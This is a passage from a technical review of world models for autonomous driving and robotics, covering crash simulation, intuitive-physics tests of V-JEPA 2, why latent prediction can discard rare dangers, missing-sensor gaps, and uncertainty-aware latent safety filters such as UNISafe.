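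How much this matters depends on the use. In a simulation test, an engineer chooses the event, so the model has to predict the consequences correctly but doesn't need an accurate probability for the event itself. Waymo gives the example of using the model to test whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. If the model tends to make other drivers brake or swerve in time, as Vista and GEM sometimes did, the simulation will make driving on look safe too often. A planner choosing actions on the road would need accurate probabilities as well.

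The fleet's safety record doesn't settle the question. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by the time of the announcement, and the company says they have improved road safety. But crash records measure the whole driving system, including its sensors, its planning software and the choice of where it operates. The Waymo World Model is a simulator for training and testing that system, so the fleet's crash rate is not a reliable measure of the simulator's quality.

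### Measured tests of generated crashes

Other developers' models have done poorly at generating crashes in researchers' tests. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's Sora was asked for two cars colliding at full speed at an intersection, it produced a car that spun erratically and changed shape. Nvidia's Cosmos also failed to produce a plausible crash. The paper's own model, trained on crash footage, did better. However, it can be given boxes marking where each vehicle will be in later frames, and its task is then closer to filling in the images than to predicting an accident.

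Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, went beyond appearance and measured the physics. They assembled 25,000 simulated and 12,000 real collision sequences, and wrote software that estimates each vehicle's position and speed from a generated video. One of their measures is the change in total momentum at impact, divided by the sum of the vehicles' momentum magnitudes before it:

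J = |p_after − p_before| / Σ mᵢ|vᵢ|

Here pᵢ = mᵢvᵢ is each vehicle's momentum (mass times velocity), and p is the total. If a car moving at 10 metres a second hits a stationary car of the same mass and the two move off together at 5 metres a second, momentum is conserved and J is 0. If they both move off at 10 metres a second instead, the total momentum doubles and J is 1. The kinetic energy also doubles, which a separate measure penalizes.

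Chen and colleagues found that videos of high visual quality often severely violated physical law, and that both small and large models had notable deficiencies. This is a serious problem for simulating how badly a crash would injure someone. It is less damaging to the claim that broad pretraining teaches a model to predict a crash, because a model could predict the contact correctly and get the aftermath wrong.

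### How V-JEPA 2 learns from general video

V-JEPA 2 is a better place to look for general knowledge in the latent itself, because it learns by predicting the latents of hidden video patches, each 16 pixels square and spanning two frames. To predict the latents for a hidden part of a ball's flight, the network has to capture something about how balls move.

A model could succeed trivially at this task by giving every video the same latent, which researchers call collapse. V-JEPA models avoid this because their targets come from the slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training error does not adjust directly. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) puts the training of one public V-JEPA 2 model at about 405 million clip presentations, drawn from some 22 million samples. The training procedure makes no reference to danger, so a near miss gets no more weight than an empty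 road.

### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible ones, such as a toy that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. Researchers adapted this violation-of-expectation test to video models by using prediction error as a measure of surprise. The model encodes the first frames of a video and predicts the latents of the later frames. The prediction error is the distance between these latents and those of the frames that actually follow. Researchers measure it for each video in a matched pair, one possible and one impossible, and count the model as correct if the impossible video has the higher error, so guessing would score 50%.

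In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported that the original V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, without any training on these tests. Untrained networks scored much closer to chance. A version trained on just 1,289 hours of instructional video also scored well on IntPhys. This is the best evidence that ordinary footage can teach a model basic facts about objects, such as that they continue to exist when out of sight.

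However, the V-JEPA models did not do significantly better than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collision or solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. A driving model would need these two principles most. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow such interactions between objects.

The high scores also did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests models on realistic environments, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on the test's held-out videos, against 92.4% for people. On the original IntPhys, V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2%, well below its predecessor's 98.3%, despite training on a much larger collection. The memory that IntPhys 2 requires may explain the low score there, but driving requires it too, for example when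 a child walks behind a van.

The results also depend on how researchers run the test. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of starting frames that gave each model its best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that an original V-JEPA model scores only 50.7% on GRASP when that number is fixed at two. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) adds that the models' surprise rises and falls in much the same way during possible and impossible videos, so a little noise can determine which video has the higher average.

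A model can reach the correct answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible, and compared the prediction error there with the error over the whole prediction. For an early version of a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the model got the right answer overall, but its error at the violation would have given the wrong one.

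In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found a particularly clear failure in V-JEPA 2. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
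| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The model therefore appeared to handle the opening correctly, but its errors for the platform were backwards, with the possible event producing the higher error. The single error threshold that Hristov and colleagues set for calling an event impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip of a ball landing normally on the platform, so an alarm based on it would be useless.

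A more basic objection to treating surprise as evidence about danger is that surprise compares a prediction with what then happened, whereas a planner needs the right prediction beforehand. A car hitting a pedestrian breaks no law of physics, so a model that predicted the collision should not register surprise. A model that predicted the car would stop would register surprise, but only once the frames showing the impact arrived. Passing the test may show that a model has some of the knowledge needed to predict a crash, but direct tests of whether V-JEPA 2's latents predict collisions are much more relevant.

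### LeWorldModel and the value of a general encoder

A small model can do well on a violation-of-expectation test without broad pretraining. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a model with about 15 million parameters from scratch for each of several simulated tasks, such as pushing a block or moving a cube with a robot arm. Training takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. The encoder turns each image into a latent of 192 numbers, and the training error has only two terms:

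L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latents. The second prevents collapse by pushing the latents towards a distribution that is bell-shaped in every direction, and it measures the fit along 1,024 random directions. The weight λ is normally 0.1. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of block-pushing trials, against 92% for DINO-WM, and planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM is built on a frozen general-purpose image encoder.

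In three of these environments, Maes and colleagues instantly moved objects to random positions partway through a normal sequence. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly each time (p < 0.01). A sudden change of color caused a smaller rise that was not significant. Hristov and colleagues later found the model more sensitive to color than this suggests. They compared a recoloring with a wrong action that altered the picture by the same amount, and the recoloring raised the error more at the two higher strengths.

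LeWorldModel's probes provide better evidence for broad pretraining than its surprise scores do. In the robot-arm task, Maes and colleagues used linear probes to estimate how fast the arm's joints were moving. The estimates correlated with the true speeds at 0.76 for DINO-WM, whose encoder had learned from about 124 million images, but at only 0.10 for LeWorldModel. For the rotation of the gripper, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.12. The researchers suggest that large-scale pretraining explains the advantage. But DINO-WM also represents each image with about 200 times as many tokens, which gives it far more room for such details. Despite its richer latents, DINO-WM's surprise score did not rise significantly when the cube jumped to a new place.

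A latent can contain physical information that does not show up in the model's own prediction error. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on frozen models using labelled examples of possible and impossible events. They counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. With V-JEPA 2's latents, a linear probe passed 38.6% of scenes. A probe that could compare different moments in the clip passed 66.0%, though this figure varied widely between training runs.

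This supports the idea that a modest number of labels can draw out knowledge the model already has, since IntPhys 2 has labels for only 258 scenes. But the more flexible probe may have learned some of the physics itself. VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, got the highest score in the comparison, 73.9%, so Punzo and colleagues found no simple ranking of training objectives.

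## The view that training objectives and sensors decide what the latent keeps

On the third view, a world model trained on more recordings of the same kind may still fail to represent rare dangerous events. The training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, can be just as low when the latent leaves out the danger, and the sensors may never have captured it.

### What an average loss rewards

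Training usually minimizes a loss, the model's prediction error averaged over all the training frames, so large errors on rare frames can have little effect on it. If one frame in 100,000 shows a collision and the model's error on those frames is 100 times the usual error, the loss is only about 0.1% higher than if the model predicted collisions as well as everything else. Training on ten times as much driving wouldn't change the collision frames' share of the loss. A 0.2% improvement in predicting road surfaces and clouds would lower the loss about twice as much as removing all of the extra error on collisions.

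With unlimited capacity and training time, the model could still reduce its error on every frame, including rare ones such as collisions. The arithmetic matters when the model can't do this, for instance because the latent is too small to hold everything or because training stops when the average error levels off.

Developers can make rare events count for more in training. Giving each collision frame 1,000 times the usual weight would make these frames account for half the loss, but with only ten collisions in the data, the model might just memorize those ten. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* also changes the weighting, but within each frame, by giving extra weight to road users. *PROWL* (2026), which tests its method in Minecraft, instead searches for action sequences that the model predicts badly and concentrates training on those it has not yet learned.

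Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, studied the effect of adding common examples without adding rare ones. In their simulated scenes, a disc hits a movable pillar. How far the two rebound depends on their bounciness and relative mass, which can't be judged from their appearance. The model first receives a video demonstrating the current rule, then predicts a different collision under the same rule. Rare rules always supplied 5% of the training samples, while the common rule's share rose from 5% to 20% and then 80%.

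In one example, an earlier model called MaNGO received a demonstration of a rare rule but predicted motion closer to the common one. The researchers' own method, RIFT, makes the influence of frequency explicit. It gives each candidate rule a cost E for how poorly it explains the demonstration, and subtracts τ log n, where n is the number of training exposures and τ is an adjustable setting. A rare rule wins only if

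E_common − E_rare > τ log(n_common / n_rare)

With τ = 1, this threshold is zero when the two rules are equally common and about 2.8 when one is 16 times as common. Adding common examples therefore raises the evidence needed for the rare rule, even though the number of rare examples is unchanged. Setting τ to zero removes the effect without retraining.

RIFT's average position error in the two-dimensional scenes was 0.09 metres, about half of MaNGO's 0.18. Both methods used the same data, so the difference must come from their design. But the scenes had only two simple objects, and accidents are far rarer than a ratio of 16 to 1.

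### Why latent prediction favors slow features

A model that predicts pixels has to account for whatever the camera records. In a JEPA, the encoder also produces the prediction target, so training can lower the error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. Slow features, which hardly change from one frame to the next, are the easiest to predict.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, worked out an extreme case. They considered videos of a moving dot over a background of random noise that differs between videos but stays fixed within each one. A JEPA can then reach a loss of zero without representing the dot:

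1. The encoder copies some numbers from the background and ignores the dot.
2. The dynamics model outputs the latent it received, which is exactly right because the background has not changed.
3. The latents still vary from video to video, so the terms that prevent collapse are satisfied too.

Training on a million such sequences produced much the same failure. Probes could locate the dot when the background changed in every frame, because the encoder had learned to ignore the unpredictable noise. When the background stayed fixed, the JEPAs did badly, even after the researchers tuned the models' settings. Models that reconstructed the images did well with both backgrounds except at the highest noise levels. The researchers suggested that a JEPA trained on dashcam video might focus on cloud patterns instead of the behavior of other road users.

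In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in more recent models. In Dino, one of their test games, a dinosaur must jump over a cactus, with clouds, a row of hearts and a plain sky in the background. They trained several models on ten million episodes, then tested how well flexible probes could recover each part of the scene from the latent. In the table, 0 means perfect recovery and 1 means no better than always guessing the average.

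| Part of the scene | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Hearts | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.787 | 0.006 |
| Clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 1.075 | 0.037 |
| Dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.434 | 0.011 |

LeWorldModel kept the sky and the hearts but lost most information about the cactus, the only thing that can end the game. It also lost the dinosaur, which an encoder with random weights had preserved fairly well. The probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1. This rise did not show in the training loss, and further training did not reverse it. Lack of space can't explain it, since the latent has 192 numbers and eight are enough to describe the game's state.

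MotionJEPA adds a training task that slow features cannot solve. It subtracts each image from the next one, encodes the difference, and trains the model to predict that encoding from the two images' latents, so the latents must contain information about whatever moved. On four control tasks with a fixed wood-grain background, plans made with MotionJEPA succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 20% for LeWorldModel.

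Broadly pretrained encoders don't fully avoid the problem. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) examined three and found that the largest source of variation in their latents was mainly background and layout. DINO-WM, which plans with one of these encoders, did much worse at navigating a simple maze when the background changed. This failure is different because the latents may still contain the relevant information, but the model built on them responds to a new background as if it were a new situation.

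### Features that help to predict others

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that a JEPA may keep an unpredictable feature because it may help to predict others. A traffic light might change at random, but its current color helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. Slow-feature bias seems to imply that a JEPA will drop anything unpredictable, which the paper considers too pessimistic.

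They prove that an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set of features S that maximizes

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

among the sets that fit the latent. Here Yₜ(S) is the features' values at time t, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the present values reduces uncertainty about the next ones. In their experiment, a light with a random color appeared beside two pictures, and sometimes determined which picture would be replaced next. The more often it did so, the better probes could read its color from the latent, although its next color remained completely unpredictable.

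The latent could keep a pedestrian's step off the kerb for the same reason, because it helps to predict where the pedestrian will be next and what nearby cars will do. But mutual information is an average over the training data, so information that is rarely useful adds little to it. If a collision is imminent in one frame in 100,000, whether one is coming has an entropy of about 0.00018 bits, so predicting it perfectly cannot add more than that to the average. A traffic light that is red half the time and fully determines the cyclist's next move can add one bit, more than 5,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, since a collision also changes many other things in later frames.

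A larger latent may not help if a feature has no predictive value. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained models on tiny images with a patch in one corner that switched at random between two states. The patch determined the best action, but no action could change it. With four predictive objectives that used no reward, linear probes identified the patch's state with only 51% or 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Enlarging a JEPA's latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the accuracy only from 51% to 56%.

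Training the latent to reconstruct the image preserved the patch perfectly, and so did training it to predict the reward. Reward labels on only 2% of steps were enough for 77% accuracy. Labels for harm might work the same way. But Pendharkar's patch affected the reward at every step, so 2% of steps contained many useful examples, while 2% of ordinary driving would contain hardly any harm to label.

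The patch is also an extreme case, since it carries no information about the rest of the image or its own future. The car can't control a child running towards the road either, but the child's current movement predicts the next one. None of these experiments with dots, games and patches shows that a large model such as V-JEPA 2 would leave the child out of its latent.

The slow-feature argument also applies less to models that generate video, such as Vista, because they have to reproduce what the camera records. But Sobal and colleagues note that reconstruction treats important and unimportant objects alike, so small objects can vanish.

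### Perfect predictions that leave out the danger

A latent can omit a danger even when the model predicts the next latent without any error. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove this for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Baₜ

A mode is a direction in which the state is multiplied by a fixed factor λ at every step if nobody intervenes. When the size of λ exceeds 1, the mode is unstable and small disturbances grow, as when a balanced pole starts to tip. The encoder is also linear, so the latent is zₜ = Fxₜ, apart from a constant.

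Their Lemma 1 concerns systems that a controller with access to the full state could stabilize. Under the lemma, a controller with access only to the latents can do so if and only if the encoder leaves every mode with |λ| ≥ 1 visible, meaning that no nonzero direction v satisfies Av = λv, |λ| ≥ 1 and Fv = 0. If such a v existed, two starting states that differed only along v would lead to the same latents and actions, and the difference between them would never shrink.

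According to Lemma 2, standard training doesn't guarantee this condition. For some unstable systems and some distributions of training data, an encoder that discards all the unstable modes still minimizes both the prediction error and SIGReg, the anti-collapse term in LeWorldModel's loss.

A robot with two variables makes this concrete. Let u be how far it leans and s a wobble in its arm, with an action a that affects both:

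uₜ₊₁ = 1.2uₜ + aₜ

sₜ₊₁ = 0.5sₜ + aₜ

Suppose the encoder keeps only the wobble, so z = s. The dynamics model zₜ₊₁ = 0.5zₜ + aₜ is then exactly right at every step, whatever the robot does. If both variables start at 1 and the robot takes no action, they develop as follows:

| Step | Wobble s, in the latent | Lean u, missing from the latent | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
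| 5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 38.3 | 0 |

After 20 steps, the lean has grown about 38-fold while the latent has almost reached zero. A planner that aims for a latent of zero would do nothing, because in its model the robot has come to rest. If the latent included the lean, the simple rule a = −0.7u would halve the lean at each step. More recordings would not expose the problem, because the model already makes no prediction errors.

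An encoder that kept only the lean would also predict perfectly, so prediction error doesn't favor either one. Lemma 2 proves only that such failures are possible. How often they occur depends on the data and on how training selects among equally good solutions.

In one test, Toso and colleagues trained a model with a single-number latent on a similar system, with a factor of 1.25 for the unstable mode and 0.85 for the stable one. The starting states varied 30 times as much along the stable mode as along the unstable one. The model learned an unstable direction far from the true one, and a controller based on it failed. They chose the uneven spread to imitate real recordings, because a policy that avoids disaster seldom strays far in an unstable direction. This resembles survivorship bias, but the safe recordings affect the encoder as well as the predicted outcomes.

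### Recovering actions from the latent

Their remedy is a second training task called endpoint inverse dynamics. A decoder receives the first and last latents of a short window and has to recover all the actions in between. The encoder must then preserve whatever those actions changed.

In the robot example, a window of one step would not be enough, because the decoder could compute a₀ = s₁ − 0.5s₀ from the wobble alone. Over two steps, the wobble gives

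s₂ = 0.25s₀ + 0.5a₀ + a₁

which is one equation with two unknown actions. The lean supplies a second equation:

u₂ = 1.44u₀ + 1.2a₀ + a₁

Recovering both actions exactly therefore requires a latent that contains the lean as well as the wobble.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. If the system is linear, the recorded actions vary enough, and the decoder recovers the actions exactly, the encoder must have kept every direction that actions can reach within the window. Theorem 2 shows that, under some further conditions, the directions that actions affect most strongly converge to the unstable ones as the window grows. In the example, each unit of the first action in a ten-step window shifts the final lean by about 5.2 units, but the wobble by only 0.002.

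In practice, the decoder doesn't recover the actions exactly, and the researchers use its error as an additional training signal. They tested the method in three simulated environments: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Walker2D (a two-legged robot) and PointMaze (steering a point through a maze). Each result is based on ten trials. The ranges in the table cover models trained to predict one step or several.

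| Test | Prediction with SIGReg | Prediction with action recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, linear controller | 0% success | 100% success |
| CartPole, sampling planner | 100% success | 100% success |
| Walker2D, distance walked | 0.06–0.66 m | 9.15 m |
| PointMaze, sampling planner | 90% success | 90–100% success |

The improvement with the linear controller is large, but the second row makes it weaker evidence for the view. A sampling planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the best. It balanced the pole every time with the SIGReg latents, so they must have retained enough information about the tilt. The linear controller relies on a simple approximation of the dynamics near the upright position, and that approximation was poor. The CartPole encoder even received the pole's angle and speed directly, alongside the images. So in CartPole, at least, standard training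 kept the information about the tilt but made it harder for the linear controller to use.

The researchers also tried freezing a pretrained image encoder and training a small network on top of it. With action recovery, the linear controller balanced perfectly when the encoder was iBOT but never succeeded when it was DINOv2. They conclude that the method can't restore information the frozen encoder has discarded.

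A more serious limitation is that action recovery preserves only what the actions affect. Karmann and colleagues found this in Golf, a game in which the player steers a ball around moving obstacles. A model trained with inverse dynamics retained the ball almost perfectly, with a probe error of 0.002, but practically nothing about the two kinds of obstacle, with errors of 1.000 and 0.986. A driving model with such a latent would represent the car's own movement well but not the pedestrian ahead.

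Human driving data might reduce this problem, because drivers brake in response to pedestrians, so their actions contain information about the pedestrians. Pendharkar found that inverse dynamics could retain the uncontrollable patch when the recorded actions depended on it. But a driving model could probably infer braking from how the camera's view changes, without representing the pedestrian.

### Dangers that the sensor does not record

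No training objective can recover information that never reached the encoder. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish two ways this can happen. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but not beforehand. The researchers built an experiment with a real robot arm for each gap.

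In the estimation gap experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. An ordinary camera can show that some wax has melted, but a thermal camera measures its temperature. The team trained two world models on 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan. One model used only the ordinary camera, and the other used both cameras. Each model had a latent safety filter that could override the default action of leaving the pan on the heat.

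The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. It often intervened, but with an action that left the pan in place. This may be because the camera-only model's rollouts wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of the test sequences, compared with 0.4% with both cameras. In one example, the model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Training on such rollouts gives a filter little incentive to lift the pan rather than leave it in place.

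In a simulated version, a vehicle heated up while it was inside a hot zone, but the ordinary camera showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. The filter that used only this camera learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, where it overheated but no image ever showed a failure. With a thermal camera, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

To test the prediction gap, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could see spilled grains but not the bottle's contents, while a touch sensor on the gripper's finger gave some indication of whether the bottle was full. Half of the 650 training recordings used an empty bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch gave such a low estimate for only one of the movements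 that caused a spill.

Missing information doesn't fully explain this optimism. If half the bottles are full and a movement reliably empties a full one, the best forecast from the camera alone is about 50%, whereas the system predicted less than 20%. Uncertainty about when the rice will start to flow would lower the best forecast somewhat, but part of the error may come from the dynamics model or the classifier.

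### Measuring what a sensor reveals

To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure the mutual information between an observation X and a safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe":

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term is hard to compute, so they train a linear probe that outputs a probability Q(Y | X) for each label and use the bound

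I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q(Y | X)]

Dividing by H(Y) gives a score that is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wax, ordinary camera | 0.22 | 87% |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.80 | 97% |
| Wax, both | 0.85 | 98% |
| Rice, ordinary camera | 0.96 | 99% |
| Rice, touch | 0.22 | 84% |
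| Rice, both | 0.97 | 99.5% |

For the wax, a probe using the ordinary camera is 87% accurate but removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether a moment is safe. Roughly one moment in ten was unsafe in the wax rollouts, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would be right about 90% of the time and remove none of that uncertainty. The share removed depends on the encoder and the probe as well as the sensor, so a low value doesn't prove that the camera image contains no more information.

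The camera's near-perfect score for rice shows that the measure can miss a prediction gap, because a spill is easy to recognize on camera once it has happened. The researchers therefore also classified the outcomes of 16-step rollouts. The two rice models still had almost equal F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms), at 0.988 for the camera alone and 0.991 with touch. The difference appeared only in cases where their predictions conflicted. In those cases, the camera-only model was right about 25% of the time and the model with touch about 75%.

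Both measures require someone to have identified and labelled the danger. In the wax experiment, the labels came from the thermal camera. A developer with only ordinary video could not have run the test, and might not have known there was anything to test for.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues also tried using the thermal camera only during training. The encoder receives ordinary images, but the model must also reconstruct the thermal images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera on board.

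This did not add temperature information to the ordinary images, and the encoder's mutual-information score was 0.15, no better than before. But the rollouts improved, with an F1 score of 0.94, up from 0.90 for the original camera-only model. The model with both cameras scored 0.99. The model probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, even though it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was.

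But this filter was unnecessarily cautious. Based on temperatures converted from the thermal images' brightness, it stepped in at about 67°C on average, compared with 71°C for the filter with both cameras, and the temperature at which it stepped in varied nearly three times as much. In a kitchen, such a filter could take food off the heat long before it was done.

For the rice task, the team did not change the world models but lowered the predicted risk at which the robot stops, calibrating the threshold separately for each model. With either model, the robot then spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only robot completed the motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch.

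## The view that a system can be made safe around an unreliable latent

The fourth view is that a machine can be cautious about things it can't identify, just as a driver slows down for a strange shape in the road before working out what it is. Nobody can list every danger in advance or record enough examples of each, but ordinary data contain plenty of examples of normal situations. A monitor that recognizes those can treat everything else as a reason for caution. The rarity of accidents then helps, because the states that lead to them should look unfamiliar. Such a monitor might even protect against dangers its developers never thought of.

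This approach works only if the monitor flags dangerous states as unfamiliar, the machine has a cautious action that is actually safe, and false alarms are rare enough that the machine can still do its job.

### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed the basic latent safety filter. One of its tasks was to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles, a failure that is easy to see but hard to define with a formula.

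The first step is to train a failure classifier. People label recorded images by whether any sweets have spilled, and a small network learns to give each latent z a margin ℓ(z), positive for safe latents and negative for failures.

The classifier recognizes a spill only once it has happened, so the second step is to compute a safety value that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z′ is the latent that the dynamics model predicts after action a. Suppose the bag is intact, with a margin of 0.8. Pulling it sharply leads to a latent with a value of −0.6, and lowering it leads to one with a value of 0.5. The robot can lower it, so V is 0.5. Just after a sharp pull, the sweets may still be in the bag, with a margin of 0.7. But if every available action leads to a latent with a value of −0.6, V is −0.6 and the spill is unavoidable.

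A network learns these values by trial and error inside the world model's rollouts, so the real robot doesn't spill anything during training. Training also produces a backup policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value.

In the last step, while the robot is working, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If that latent's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the backup action.

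In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%. With the real arm and a policy that had learned a bad grasp, it reduced runs with a spill from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, and three of those four lost only one sweet.

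These results don't yet support the fourth view, because the training data were far from ordinary, with spills in 150 of the 1,300 Skittles recordings. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe training data. The filter still worked when they changed the color of the Skittles bag, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. They suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had learned only how Skittles bags behave.

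### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When a rollout took the car into that region, the model moved it instantly to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts would treat entering the region as harmless.

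Their solution, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks that start from different random weights. Each learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. The networks tend to agree where there are many recordings and to disagree where there are few. UNISafe measures the disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is uncertain but the situation is familiar. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large.

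The detector has to use the action as well as the latent because dynamics models often map unfamiliar situations to familiar-looking latents. In one test with the simulated car, a detector that used only the latent led to a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for UNISafe. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe states, so guessing scores 0.5.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold for u by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to limit how often a certain kind of error occurs. In a block-stacking task, they set aside 100 recordings and found, for each one, the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stayed below. They used the 96th smallest of these levels as the threshold. The level for a new recording from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This limits false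 alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar transitions go undetected.

UNISafe counts any transition above the threshold as a failure, then computes the safety value as before. The backup policy therefore learns to steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

Seo and colleagues tested how much this helps when failures are missing from the data. They started with 1,000 recordings in which the car always avoided an obstacle, then added recordings of random driving.

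| Random recordings added | Failures in the data | Balanced accuracy, basic filter | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no recorded failures, the basic filter did no better than guessing, while UNISafe identified most unsafe states. This strongly supports the fourth view, but the test was favorable to it. The car had avoided exactly the states from which it could not escape a collision, so the unfamiliar states were nearly the same as the dangerous ones. The exception was outside the arena, where the car was safe but the data were sparse. Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty for unfamiliarity there using the car's true position, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

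In the block-stacking task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Basic filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
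| UNISafe, trained on successes and failures | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The third row is closest to the case of a developer who has only ordinary data. The filter prevented about a third of the failures, although its training data contained none. When a different policy controlled the arm, however, it reduced failures only from 44% to 38%, whereas UNISafe reduced them to 15%.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the basic filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The training data for both filters included 90 failures.

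### When a hidden danger looks familiar

Disagreement is useful only if it stays high when the predictions are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that it often doesn't. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks, then carried out the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position grew.

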